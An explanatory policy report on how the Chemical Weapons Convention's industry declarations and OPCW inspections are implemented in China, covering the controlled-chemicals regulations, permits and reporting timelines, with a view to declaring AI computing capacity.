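# China's chemical industry declarations and OPCW inspections, and what they suggest about declaring computing capacity

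## What the Convention requires of chemical companies and governments

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose staff, the Technical Secretariat, check that states keep to the treaty. Much of the treaty deals with chemical weapons and the factories that made them, but Article VI also requires each member to report every year on certain kinds of civilian chemical plant and to let OPCW inspectors into them.

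China declares more of these plants than any other state and has received more inspections of them. A government that makes its chemical companies report their activity and admit foreign inspectors might be able to do the same with companies that run large computing centres for artificial intelligence. Whether it could depends partly on what the Convention requires of a chemical company and on who imposes those requirements.

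### Why a weapons treaty reaches civilian plants

No treaty could simply ban the ingredients of chemical weapons, because many of them are also used to make things that people buy. Sulfur monochloride, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas, but according to the OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2009), manufacturers use it mainly to make vulcanising agents for rubber, and also for dyes, pesticides, pharmaceuticals and paper. Phosphorus trichloride is used to make pesticides, flame retardants for plastics, and nerve agents. Triethanolamine can be used to make a nitrogen mustard, yet the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, counted 129 countries that had reported trade in it since 2017.

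The drafters therefore defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, as printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only while the types and quantities fit those purposes. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage to make a toxic chemical. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Phosphorus trichloride, for example, is lawful when intended for making pesticides but is a chemical weapon when intended for making nerve agents.

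An outsider who wants to judge what a chemical is for needs to know who makes it, how much they make, and where it goes next, because the chemical's container doesn't show its purpose. Companies hold most of that information. Equipment raises the same problem, and in *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW names the repurposing of existing chemical facilities as one way chemical weapons could return.

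### The three Schedules

An annex to the treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called Schedules, by the risk they pose and how much legitimate use they have. The lists determine what states must report but not what is illegal, because the test of purpose applies to every toxic chemical. Chlorine, for example, is not on any of the lists, but attackers have used it as a weapon.

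Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A state may possess no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. With narrow exceptions, it must make them at a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. Schedule 1 rarely affects commercial industry.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but are not made in large commercial quantities by industry. The usual example is thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. WordDisk's *List of Schedule 2 substances (CWC)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes its use as a solvent in inks. Part A of the Schedule lists toxic chemicals, and part B lists precursors. Some entries in part B cover whole families of molecules, so a company cannot always find its product by looking for the name.

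Schedule 3 covers chemicals that armies have used as weapons, or that can be used to make them, but that industry may still produce in bulk. It includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War and now a raw material for plastics, and all three precursors in the rubber, pesticide and triethanolamine examples above.

The lists change slowly. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that members first agreed to amend them in 2019, twenty-two years after the treaty came into force. The new Schedule 1 entries took effect in June 2020.

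### The plants that make everything else

The treaty also requires reporting on a fourth class of chemicals, discrete organic chemicals (DOCs), which partly closes a gap left by the Schedules. If states had to report only on scheduled chemicals, they could keep a large, flexible organic chemicals industry entirely hidden from the OPCW. A DOC is any carbon compound, other than the oxides and sulfides of carbon and metal carbonates, that is identifiable by name, by structural formula if known, and by registry number if it has one. Aspirin, acetone and most other products of a modern chemical plant are DOCs.

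A DOC that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine is called a PSF chemical. The treaty sets a lower reporting threshold for PSF chemicals because a plant that already handles these elements is closer to being able to make the agents on Schedule 1. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur.

A site that synthesises unscheduled DOCs above a set tonnage is an "other chemical production facility", or OCPF. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt, including much of the oil industry. The concern with OCPFs is what their equipment could do, regardless of what it is making now. The UK government (2016) told companies that these sites are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities", and India's national authority, the NACWC, says they are declared because they are easy to misuse.

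China's own regulations divide all these chemicals into four categories, of which the fourth corresponds to DOCs.

### Who must declare, and whom the OPCW may inspect

Under the Convention, a plant is a relatively self-contained production area, often a single building or workshop. A plant site is one or more plants under one operational control, together with their shared offices, laboratories and warehouses. States declare plant sites, but most thresholds apply to what an individual plant does.

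The Verification Annex, the part of the treaty with the detailed rules, sets the following quantities. All are amounts per calendar year.

| Class | Activity that counts | State must declare the site above | OPCW may routinely inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | Any amount at an approved facility; laboratories making under 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt | Every declared facility |
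| Schedule 2, part A: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A: other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B: precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled DOCs | Production by synthesis, whole site | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |
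| PSF chemicals | Production by synthesis, per plant | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical |

NACWC's *Thresholds*, a page of guidance for Indian companies, says the inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold. That is true of Schedule 2, but the ratio is nearer seven for Schedule 3 and PSF chemicals, and for ordinary DOCs the two thresholds are the same. Somewhat oddly, a site whose only product is 150 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride must therefore appear in the national declaration but makes too little for routine inspection, while a site that makes 201 tonnes of aspirin makes enough.

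The activities that count toward declaration also depend on the schedule. The Convention defines production as forming a chemical by reaction, processing as a physical step such as blending or purifying, and consumption as converting the chemical into another one. All three count for Schedule 2 chemicals, but only production counts for Schedule 3. A company that buys thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and turns it all into something else therefore does not declare that use.

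The years that count also differ by class. A Schedule 2 site must be declared if it crossed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to cross it in the next year. A Schedule 3 site must be declared if it crossed the threshold last year or expects to next year, and an OCPF only if it crossed the threshold last year.

Declarations require less detail as the risk falls. For a Schedule 2 plant, the state reports the owner, the building, the exact quantities, the purposes and the customers' lines of business. It must also report the plant's production capacity for each chemical, which the treaty defines as the output demonstrated in test runs under the best conditions or, if that is not available, the output expected from the design. For Schedule 3, the state reports quantities in broad bands, the highest being "above 100,000 tonnes". For an OCPF, it reports the owner, the address,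 the main activities, a rough count of plants and a band for total output, but need not name the individual chemicals. Of the large industrial classes, only Schedule 2 requires states to declare what a plant could make as well as what it did make, which matters for anyone adapting the system to computing capacity.

States also declare national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. The Secretariat can then compare one state's reported exports with another's reported imports, which should be similar.

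### The yearly calendar

A state must report its plans for Schedule 1 facilities at least 90 days before each year begins, and its plans for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites at least 60 days before. If a company later adds to its Schedule 2 or 3 plans, the state must declare the addition at least five days before the work starts. The state must report past activities, including an updated list of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), within 90 days after the year ends. States do not have to declare plans for OCPFs.

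The OPCW Secretariat's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the deadlines under these rules. Plans for 2026 were due on 2 October 2025 for Schedule 1 and on 1 November 2025 for the other two Schedules. Reports on 2025 were due on 31 March 2026, and seventy-two states met that deadline, including six that had nothing to declare.

States often file late. Twenty-one states with declarable activities missed the deadline for their 2024 reports, Belgium by one day and Denmark by just over two weeks. China filed its 2024 reports on time, on 12 and 21 March 2025, and its 2026 plans for Schedules 2 and 3 on 31 October 2025, a day before the deadline. This is decent evidence that its administration can gather figures from a very large industry on schedule, but not that the figures are right.

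### From the company to The Hague

The Convention binds states, so chemical companies have no direct obligations to the OPCW. Governments must impose the Convention's requirements on them through domestic law.

Article VII obliges each member to take the measures it needs to carry out the treaty. The state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. Article VI also requires it to declare plants and give inspectors access. The OPCW stresses the importance of national measures because the checks are intrusive and cover private enterprises as well as government facilities. A government cannot meet these obligations without the legal power to demand a private firm's production figures and to bring foreign inspectors into its plants.

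The treaty is much less specific about how states should obtain those figures. It requires them to criminalize chemical weapons activity, but it sets no penalty for a company that reports late, incorrectly or not at all. Each state decides how to penalize these failures, and national systems can differ most on this point.

Every member must designate a national authority as the point of contact between its companies and the OPCW. This may be a separate agency or, where there is little industry to declare, one or two officials in a ministry. In China, an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) does this work. The ministry also regulates much of the country's telecommunications and computing. India's statute, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon, gives a fair idea of the job: the authority collects data from industry, files the declarations, coordinates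 inspections and checks that the information is accurate and complete.

In Britain, an Act of 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information on request and to admit OPCW inspectors, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. They enter their figures in a secure online database, and the authority sends the declarations to The Hague through an encrypted exchange. In the 2024 round, one organisation reported under Schedule 1, nine under Schedule 2, one under Schedule 3 and 69 as makers of DOCs. Most plant declarations therefore came from the broad DOC class, which is not tied to any listed weapon ingredient. Another 257 organisations gave figures for the national totals,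 because Britain collects those from even the smallest users.

The treaty also benefits the companies that have to file declarations. Members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members, so a country outside the treaty cuts its own industry off from suppliers and customers in member states. The treaty also requires the OPCW to protect confidential business information and avoid undue intrusion.

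The Secretariat raises apparent problems with the government. A state that struggles to compile its list of OCPFs can ask the Secretariat for help, and the two then consult to settle whether the list is complete. If the Secretariat has a doubt about a state's compliance and cannot resolve it with that state, it must inform the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The Council can ask the government to correct the problem by a set date and, in grave cases, can bring the matter to the UN Security Council. Another member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The OPCW deals with the state throughout, and any punishment of the company is up to its own government.

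## The 1995 regulations and the permits they require

China gave its government legal power over chemical companies before the Convention required it to. It signed the treaty in 1993, and in 1994 the general office of the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a notice circulating the Ministry of Chemical Industry's proposals on how to prepare for it. A set of trial rules on companies' declarations, *全国监控化学品数据申报和《禁止化学武器公约》宣布工作规范（试行）*, still lists that notice among its legal bases. On 27 December 1995 the State Council issued Order 190, the Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals (*中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例*, 1995), which took effect the same day.

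At that point nobody knew when the Convention would take effect. The 65th ratification, which started the countdown, came only in the second half of 1996, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012). China ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty came into force, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). By then the regulations had applied to companies for sixteen months, and companies had had a list of the chemicals concerned since May 1996. The Ministry of Chemical Industry had also issued detailed instructions on 10 March 1997 in its implementing rules, *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (1997). In those rules the ministry told companies that OPCW inspectors would visit once the treaty was in force.

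The regulations never mention the Convention. Their stated aims are tighter control of the chemicals, public safety and environmental protection. But there is little doubt that the State Council issued them to meet China's obligations under the treaty. Their categories follow the treaty's lists, and the compliance consultancy CIRS says this was the reason in *What is the background for the revision* (2024). A Chinese chemical company must report its figures to its own government under a domestic order, which would remain in force even if China left the treaty. The State Council, China's cabinet, could issue the order without a vote in the legislature, whereas Britain used an Act of Parliament.

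### The ministries in charge and the later changes

The Ministry of Chemical Industry ran the system at first. By December 1999, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the State Petroleum and Chemical Industry Bureau was deciding which companies could handle certain imports. MIIT, created in 2008, runs the system now. The regulations give the powers to "the State Council's department in charge of the chemical industry" without naming it, so the work could pass from one body to the next without a new order.

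The office that handles the Convention also moved within MIIT in April 2015, from the raw materials department to the production safety department, according to the office's annual report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. Seventeen government bodies meet to settle larger questions, according to the *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Provinces have their own offices, and so do cities and counties with a lot of chemical industry.

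The State Council has amended the regulations once, in January 2011, as part of a clean-up of many regulations. The change was slight, and the first seven articles, which contain the categories, the duty to report and the licence requirement, kept their exact 1995 wording.

The implementing rules changed much more. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) replaced the 1997 version with *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), in force since 1 January 2019. It had published a draft for comment in March 2018 with an explanation of its reasons, *工业和信息化部关于《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则（修订征求意见稿）公开征求意见的通知* (2018). One reason was that the OPCW was shifting from the destruction of old weapons to the monitoring of industry, and China would be most affected because it had more inspectable plants than any other country. The other was that the government was reforming its permit system, and the 1997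 rules were vague about who decided on an application, on what conditions and how fast. The revision changed the rules for nine existing permits, five handled by MIIT and four by local departments, and created no new ones.

MIIT revised the list of chemicals in 2020, after the Convention's members had added new entries to Schedule 1.

No further revision seems to be pending. *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), translated by China IP Law Update, lists 24 regulations to draft or revise and about fifty more to prepare. The controlled chemicals regulations are not among them, though the plan allows for unnamed projects and does not cover rules that MIIT can change by itself.

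### The four categories

The regulations define Category One as chemicals that can serve as chemical weapons, Category Two as those that can serve as precursors, and Category Three as those that can serve as main raw materials for making chemical weapons. Category Four covers "specific organic chemicals" other than explosives and pure hydrocarbons. The first three correspond to Schedules 1, 2 and 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the fourth to the Convention's discrete organic chemicals (DOCs).

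These definitions are rough. Phosgene, for example, is in Category Three although it is itself a poison gas. A company therefore has to check the published list to find its product's category.

Category Three is probably a little wider than Schedule 3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that in June 1998 China extended its export controls to ten chemicals that are not on the Convention's Schedules. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says a list of additions to Category Three also dates from 1998, and these are most likely the same chemicals.

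The permits that a company needs depend on the category:

| Category | Convention class | To build a plant and produce | To trade within China | To use | To import or export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Schedule 1 | MIIT approval, and only in a small facility that MIIT designates | No general trade; users contract with the designated producer | MIIT approval | State Council approval, through a designated company |
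| Two | Schedule 2 | Full chain of permits | Provincial permit | Provincial permit | MIIT approval, through a designated company |
| Three | Schedule 3 | Full chain of permits | No permit | No permit | MIIT approval, through a designated company |
| Four, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | PSF chemicals | Full chain of permits | No permit | No permit | No permit under these regulations |
| Four, all others | Other DOCs | Notice to the province | No permit | No permit | No permit under these regulations |

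Category One hardly concerns commercial companies. In 2019, the OPCW visited China's single small-scale facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence, which is part of the Academy of Military Sciences.

### The duty to report, and who has it

Article 5 of the regulations is the basis for China's declarations to the OPCW. It requires anyone who produces, trades in or uses controlled chemicals to report the relevant information and figures, and what the chemicals are used for, to the national ministry or its provincial counterpart. They must also accept checks by those departments.

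To apply the Convention's test, the authorities need to know the purpose, and Article 19 requires the actual use to match the reported one. A company that wants to change the purpose needs the consent of the office that approved the original one.

Article 5 has no minimum tonnage, so as written it covers quantities well below the Convention's thresholds. It leaves the contents of the report to "relevant state provisions". In practice, MIIT's forms determine what a company has to supply, and MIIT can change them without cabinet approval.

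The regulations apply to these activities anywhere in mainland China and make no distinction by ownership. In 1997 the Ministry of Chemical Industry removed any doubt by naming wholly foreign-owned companies, joint ventures between Chinese and foreign partners, and individual businesses among those that had to comply. The 2018 rules no longer contain this list. They simply cover everyone who produces, trades in, uses, imports or exports controlled chemicals, which comes to the same thing. (Hong Kong and Macao have their own legislation and send their declarations through Beijing.)

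Article 26 also required companies already in business in 1995 to go through the same procedures as newcomers. This was more demanding than requiring permits only for future plants, because the ministry had to find and process an existing industry.

### How a new plant gets its permits

Suppose a company wants to build a plant designed to make 1,000 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent and mustard gas precursor listed in Schedule 2. Under the 2018 rules, the company needs three decisions from MIIT before it can sell anything, and it submits each application through the province.

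The company must get approval before it starts to build. It sends an application form and supporting documents to the provincial department of industry and information technology, which has 20 working days to review them and add an opinion. MIIT then has another 20 working days to approve the project or refuse it with written reasons. The same procedure applies to expanding or converting an existing plant, so a company cannot avoid it by building a small plant and enlarging it later.

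After construction ends, the company has 40 working days to apply for an acceptance check. The province carries out the check, and MIIT must confirm the result. The plant fails if its rated capacity is 150% or more of its design capacity (for this plant, 1,500 tonnes a year or more), or if the company has seriously misled the officials. A company that fails has six months to fix the problem and apply again.

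The capacity test checks whether the company built what it said it would build. The margin is generous, since a plant able to make 1,400 tonnes would pass, and the rules do not explain how officials should determine the rated capacity. Under the March 2018 draft, experts would have verified capacity, the metering of output and the company's records, and the 40 days would have run from the end of trial production, when test results would be available. MIIT dropped both provisions from the final text.

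Even so, the test requires officials to have two capacity figures for the plant before it starts regular production. This also applies to Schedule 3 and PSF plants, so China's government collects more information about their capacity than it must declare to the OPCW.

Once the plant is accepted, the company can apply for a special production licence. The province sends experts to assess the site against a standard form and forwards their findings to MIIT, which again has 20 working days to decide. The time limits for the construction approval and the licence add up to 80 working days, or about 16 weeks. This total excludes site visits and the acceptance check, which has no deadline for officials.

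All but two of the licence conditions are what one would expect for any chemical plant. The applicant must be an organisation, not an individual, with enough money, suitable premises and equipment, and qualified staff. It must also satisfy local environmental and safety regulators.

One condition is that the company must have "the ability to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention". The 2018 rules do not define this, but the 1997 rules give a good idea of it. They required an applicant to have a full-time or part-time manager who understood the statistics on controlled chemicals, and a legal representative who knew what the Convention required of companies. The applicant also had to submit a site map, a sketch of the process, a layout of the equipment and samples of its production and sales records. An inspector would ask for much the same papers. Under the 2018 rules, a company whose output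 reaches the Convention's inspection thresholds must give OPCW inspectors data, answer their questions, show them the areas their mandate covers and help them take samples. The government therefore checks that a company can handle inspections before allowing it to make the chemical.

The other condition is a record of five years without illegal production, trade or use of controlled chemicals. For a company that depends on one licensed product, this probably matters more than the fines, which are small. The condition may not apply to a company that produced legally but misreported how much, because, read literally, it covers only those illegal activities.

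The licence lasts five years. The company must apply for renewal six months before the licence expires, and MIIT must renew it in time if the company still meets the conditions. The 1997 rules also listed grounds for revoking a licence, such as failing a spot check or lending the licence to someone else, but the 2018 rules have no such list.

For a Schedule 2 chemical such as thiodiglycol, traders and users need permits as well as producers. The producer may sell only to companies with a provincial permit to trade in the chemical or use it. Traders must check the papers of both sellers and buyers, keep copies, and send the province their sales records every January and July. An ink manufacturer that buys thiodiglycol as a solvent needs a five-year permit, and must also show a clean record and an ability to implement the Convention. These permits give the government a list of customers, which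 helps with the yearly declaration.

How well the permit system works depends heavily on provincial and city authorities, because they see the plants themselves, while MIIT mostly relies on paperwork. Some evidence suggests that their work is uneven. Huai Jinpeng, then a vice minister at MIIT, described the licensing as strict in an article for the first OPCW Day, *Implement CWC for Achivements in Chemistry Only to Benefit Human Beings* (2016), but he also listed rule-breaking by some companies and weak supervision by some local authorities among China's problems. As an official in charge of the system, he had little reason to invent these problems.

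In *关于转发《〈中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例〉实施细则》的通知*, Xinjiang's Department of Industry and Information Technology sent the 2018 rules to its local offices and described the industry as many small, scattered companies with equipment that varied widely in quality. It told the offices to find out which companies in their areas made or used controlled chemicals. More than twenty years after Order 190, a complete licensing system should have made that instruction unnecessary.

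### Plants that only file a notice

Most ordinary organic chemical plants do not need these permits. Under Article 8 of the State Council's regulations, a company that builds, expands or converts a plant for DOCs without phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine only has to notify the province before it starts. The regulations therefore allow a company to build an aspirin or acetone plant of any size without MIIT's approval and run it without a special licence, though other laws, such as those on hazardous chemicals, may still apply.

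The Convention also treats PSF chemicals more strictly than other DOCs, but China's regulations go further and require the special licence whatever the quantity. MIIT should therefore have a licence on file for every PSF plant large enough to declare, and for many that are not, so officials can notice if a licensed plant sends in no figures.

There is no such file for the other DOCs. Their makers must still report their output every year and admit inspectors above the Convention's threshold, as PSF producers must. But no official has approved the plant, recorded its capacity or checked that the company has someone who can fill in the forms, and there is no licence to renew every five years. If a company files neither the notice nor its annual reports, these regulations require no other document that would reveal the plant, so local officials would have to find it another way.

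The exemption matters because this class is large, as the British declarations show. Licensing all such plants would be expensive in a country with an industry the size of China's, and few of them are of any interest for weapons. But the exemption leaves China's declaration least protected against omissions in the class with the most plants.

### Why trade goes through designated companies

Article 14 allows only companies that the chemical and foreign trade authorities have jointly designated to import or export Category One, Two and Three chemicals and the related technology and special equipment. Everyone else, including a manufacturer without this designation, must hire a designated company as an agent.

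To export a Category Two or Three chemical, the designated company needs a guarantee from the importing country's government, or a body acting for it, that nobody will use the chemical to make weapons or pass it on to a third country. The guarantee must name the final user and give an address. MIIT has 20 working days to decide on the application. If it approves, the company can apply to the Ministry of Commerce for an export licence. For imports, the applicant must explain what the chemical is for. Applications to import or export Category One chemicals go up to the State Council.

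The regulations give no reason for this arrangement, but a government can supervise a limited number of trading companies much more easily than every chemical manufacturer with a foreign customer. The 2018 rules require each designated company to give MIIT the names of the managers responsible and copies of the identity cards of the staff who sign contracts with foreigners. The designated companies can also directly supply the import and export figures that China has to declare.

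In May 1997, less than a month after the Convention came into force, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese entities for selling Iran chemical precursors and production equipment. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said there was no evidence that the Chinese government was involved, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. China called the sanctions "totally groundless". In December it tightened the rules so that exports needed the consent of three ministries. Order 190 already provided for designated companies, so the sanctions cannot explain that provision, but the episode shows that the government could be harmed by sales it might not know about.

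The government has adjusted the arrangement when trade required it. In December 1999 it authorised intermediary companies to handle imports of triethanolamine, a widely traded Schedule 3 chemical, under the supervision of central and local officials. China passed a general Export Control Law in 2020 and regulations on dual-use goods in 2024, but the 1995 regulations still govern exports of controlled chemicals. MIIT applies the newer laws only to matters that the 1995 regulations do not cover.

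## How a plant's figures become a national declaration

Article 5 of the 1995 regulations obliges Chinese companies to report, and MIIT decides what they report and when.

MIIT now does this through trial working rules, which it issued on 19 February 2025 with immediate effect, according to ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025). The rules have seventeen articles and an appendix of definitions. They set deadlines and a checklist for companies and each level of government. One of their stated aims is to improve the quality of the national declaration.

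The rules describe how the process should work, but there is much less evidence about how closely companies and local offices follow them. They came out partway through the round of reports on 2024, so the first full round they covered was the one for 2026 plans, which began in June 2025. China was already filing on time before the rules came out, so they are not the reason it does. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), China submitted its reports on 2023 on 28 March 2024, two days before the deadline.

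### Accounts, staff and forms

Companies that make chemicals in Categories Two, Three or Four must report on the past year. So must companies that process or consume Category Two chemicals, and those that import or export chemicals in Categories Two or Three. Only companies that make, process or consume Category Two chemicals, or make Category Three chemicals, must also report their plans for the coming year. There is no minimum tonnage in the article that lists these companies.

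Each company files through an account in MIIT's online system for Convention data. The province gives a new company a code made up of two digits for the province, a letter for the city and a serial number. The company then registers, and MIIT's national implementation office, which compiles the declarations, activates the account.

The company must also appoint someone to enter the data. The working rules require this person to know some chemistry, the main contents of the Convention and the company's production, and they discourage frequent staff changes. A second person, either the company's legal representative or the head of the facility, must check the figures. If either of them leaves, the company has a month to report the replacement.

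Companies first filed online in 2015, when they reported their plans for 2016. According to the *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, China adopted a new version of the OPCW's declaration software so that companies could file, and officials at each level could manage the data, online. The system has to handle many plants, since China declared 1,425 industrial facilities in March 2015, of which 1,211 made Category Four chemicals.

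Companies must also file on paper. After entering the figures, a company exports the completed forms, stamps them with its official seal and sends them up through the local offices to the province. The rules give no reason for this, but a sealed form presumably makes it harder for a company to disown its figures later.

### The two rounds of the year

The national office starts each round with a notice to the provinces. It must send the notice for the next year's plans by 15 June, and the notice for reports on the current year by 30 November. The time limits for provinces and companies all run from the date of the notice.

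The table shows the latest dates for two recent rounds, assuming the office sent each notice on the last day allowed. Working days are Monday to Friday, excluding New Year's Day.

| Step | Time allowed after the notice | Plans for 2026 | Reports on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National office sends the notice | – | 15 June 2025 | 30 November 2025 |
| Provinces pass it to the cities, which inform companies | 10 working days | 27 June 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
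| Companies file online and on paper | 35 working days | 1 August 2025 | 19 January 2026 |
| Provinces report to the national office | 50 working days | 22 August 2025 | 9 February 2026 |
| Treaty deadline for Schedules 2 and 3 and, for past activities, OCPFs | – | 1 November 2025 | 31 March 2026 |

In the round on past activities, companies have seven weeks from the notice to declare, but the notice goes out before the year ends. A company that wants to report its full output for 2025 has to wait until the end of December, which leaves it 12 working days in January. That should be manageable if it keeps running records. When Xinjiang's Department of Industry and Information Technology passed on MIIT's 2018 rules, it told local offices to make sure that companies kept proper production ledgers and assigned someone to the declaration.

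City and provincial officials then share 15 working days, from 20 January to 9 February, to check everything. The rules do not set how long each gets. A province with a large chemical industry therefore has little time to question doubtful figures.

The national office has the next fifty days to check the entries and prepare the declaration, though in 2026 the Spring Festival holiday fell in the middle of that period. If it finds an error or something doubtful, it returns the entry to the province, which must get the company to fix it within three working days. The office then combines the figures, gets the declaration approved within the government and sends it to The Hague through diplomatic channels.

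China submitted its reports on 2024 in March 2025 and its Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 on 31 October, both ahead of their deadlines. The OPCW's note of April 2026 shows that China sent its Schedule 1 plans on 15 September, more than two weeks early. The note lists China among the states that submitted their reports on 2025 by 31 March 2026, but gives no exact date.

If the provinces kept to their deadline, the national office had the Schedule 2 and 3 plans for ten weeks before submitting them. Some provinces may have been late, the checks and approvals may have taken that long, or the office may have seen no reason to file early. The submission dates fit all three explanations.

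In the plans round, companies have to forecast output for a year that begins five months after they file. The working rules tell them to take account of market demand, maintenance and their production schedules. Some forecasts will still be too low, and the treaty requires a state to declare an increase at least five days before it happens. The working rules have no separate timetable for this, so a company would have to use the general procedure for corrections and supplements, which allows 10 working days, or less if the national office sets a shorter deadline in an urgent case. Other countries have trouble with this too. According to the OPCW's *宣布手册 2013年版* (2022), the Chinese edition of its handbook on declarations, the Secretariat often learns of additional activities only from the next annual report or during an inspection.

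### What each level checks

The company's own reviewer must make sure that the reported output matches the real output, and check that the names and address on the form agree with the business licence and permits. The names and address matter because the OPCW has to recognise the same site from one year to the next, and inspectors have to find it.

The city does a first review and adds up the figures for its area. If the city considers it necessary, it can have the county or the management of a chemical industry park verify the figures at the plant. This is the only check in the annual procedure that involves going to the plant.

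The province carries out the most detailed review and must assign staff to it. Under the working rules, the items that need most attention are capacity, output, each plant's main activities, product codes and the number of plants. Provincial staff compare a company's figures with those from other years and with those of companies that make similar products. They also check the figures against the permit files, including construction approvals, acceptance checks and special production licences.

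If a plant's permits give a design capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year and its owner now declares 3,000, checking the declaration against the permit file would reveal either a mistake or an expansion without approval. If a plant's declared output falls from 900 tonnes to 90, a comparison with earlier years would show that the figure needs checking. These checks are good for finding careless mistakes, but they work less well against a company that has understated its output by the same proportion every year, because its figures would be consistent with each other.

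The permit check also does not cover ordinary DOC plants, which do not need permits. For an aspirin plant, the province can do little more than compare this year's form with last year's and with those of other aspirin makers. The rules do not tell officials to compare declared output with electricity bills, tax records or sales invoices, although such records could reveal a plant that had understated its output or never filed.

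The province also sends the national office a list of sites that have closed permanently or whose owners have dismantled the plants. The OPCW assumes a declared OCPF is still running at the same output unless the state tells it otherwise, and has sent inspectors to plants that had stopped production. Since 2008 it has asked states to submit a complete new list of OCPFs every year instead of amending the old one, and nearly all lists now arrive that way.

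### One plant's declaration

MIIT's appendix uses glufosinate, a common weedkiller, as an example. A plant that makes it may first make two intermediates, methyldichlorophosphine and diethyl methylphosphonite, and use them up in later steps. Both intermediates are Schedule 2 chemicals, while glufosinate is a DOC.

The difference is in what the phosphorus is bonded to. One entry in Schedule 2 covers a family of chemicals, including the two intermediates, in which phosphorus is bonded to one small carbon group and no other carbon. The family is listed because sarin and VX contain the same kind of bond. In glufosinate the phosphorus is bonded to a second carbon, so it is outside the family, but it is still a PSF chemical because it contains phosphorus.

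A hypothetical company has a single workshop (the "plant" in the Convention's terms). In 2025 the workshop made and used up 2,000 tonnes of each intermediate, and it also made 2,000 tonnes of a product that was 95% glufosinate. Quantities on the forms are weights of the pure chemical, so the system multiplies 2,000 tonnes by 95% and records 1,900 tonnes of glufosinate.

The company has to declare both intermediates even though neither leaves the building. MIIT requires this whether a Schedule 2 chemical is the final product or an intermediate. The OPCW goes further and counts an intermediate that the plant never separates from the mixture, if it is stable enough to be separated. If the plant does not weigh the intermediate, the company can calculate the quantity from the chemistry of the process. This workshop is far above the one-tonne threshold for these chemicals.

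On the Schedule 2 form, the company therefore reports production and consumption of both chemicals. It also reports the workshop's capacity for making each one, normally as demonstrated in test runs. It can report the design capacity instead if the plant hasn't started up yet or the process is too unstable to measure.

The form also requires a three-digit product code for the workshop's activities. A clerk could easily choose 516, "other organic chemicals", which would cover the intermediates on their own. Under the working rules, the right code is 591, for pesticides and weedkillers, because the code should reflect all the workshop's declarable activities, not only those involving Schedule 2 chemicals. If the company also sold diethyl methylphosphonite to another glufosinate maker, it would give 591 as the final use for those sales too. If it did not know what the buyer would make, it could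 leave the final-use entry blank.

The same workshop appears in the declaration a second time because it also makes a DOC. The 1,900 tonnes of glufosinate count towards the site's total of unscheduled DOCs, but the two intermediates do not. Glufosinate again gets code 591. Each DOC can have only one code, and MIIT provides an order of priority for chemicals with several uses. Pesticides come first, so a compound that is both a pesticide and a drug ingredient gets 591.

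At this point MIIT has much more information than the OPCW will receive, because companies must report each DOC they make and the amount. The OPCW's form for the site would show only a total output range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, one DOC plant, one PSF plant and the product code.

The workshop counts as a PSF plant because it made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical in the year. The test applies to each chemical separately. If the workshop also made 20 tonnes of another phosphorus compound, the company would answer "yes" for glufosinate and "no" for the other compound. A second workshop that made 25 tonnes of one PSF chemical and 20 tonnes of another would not be a PSF plant, even though it made 45 tonnes in total. All of this output still counts towards the site's 200-tonne threshold for DOCs.

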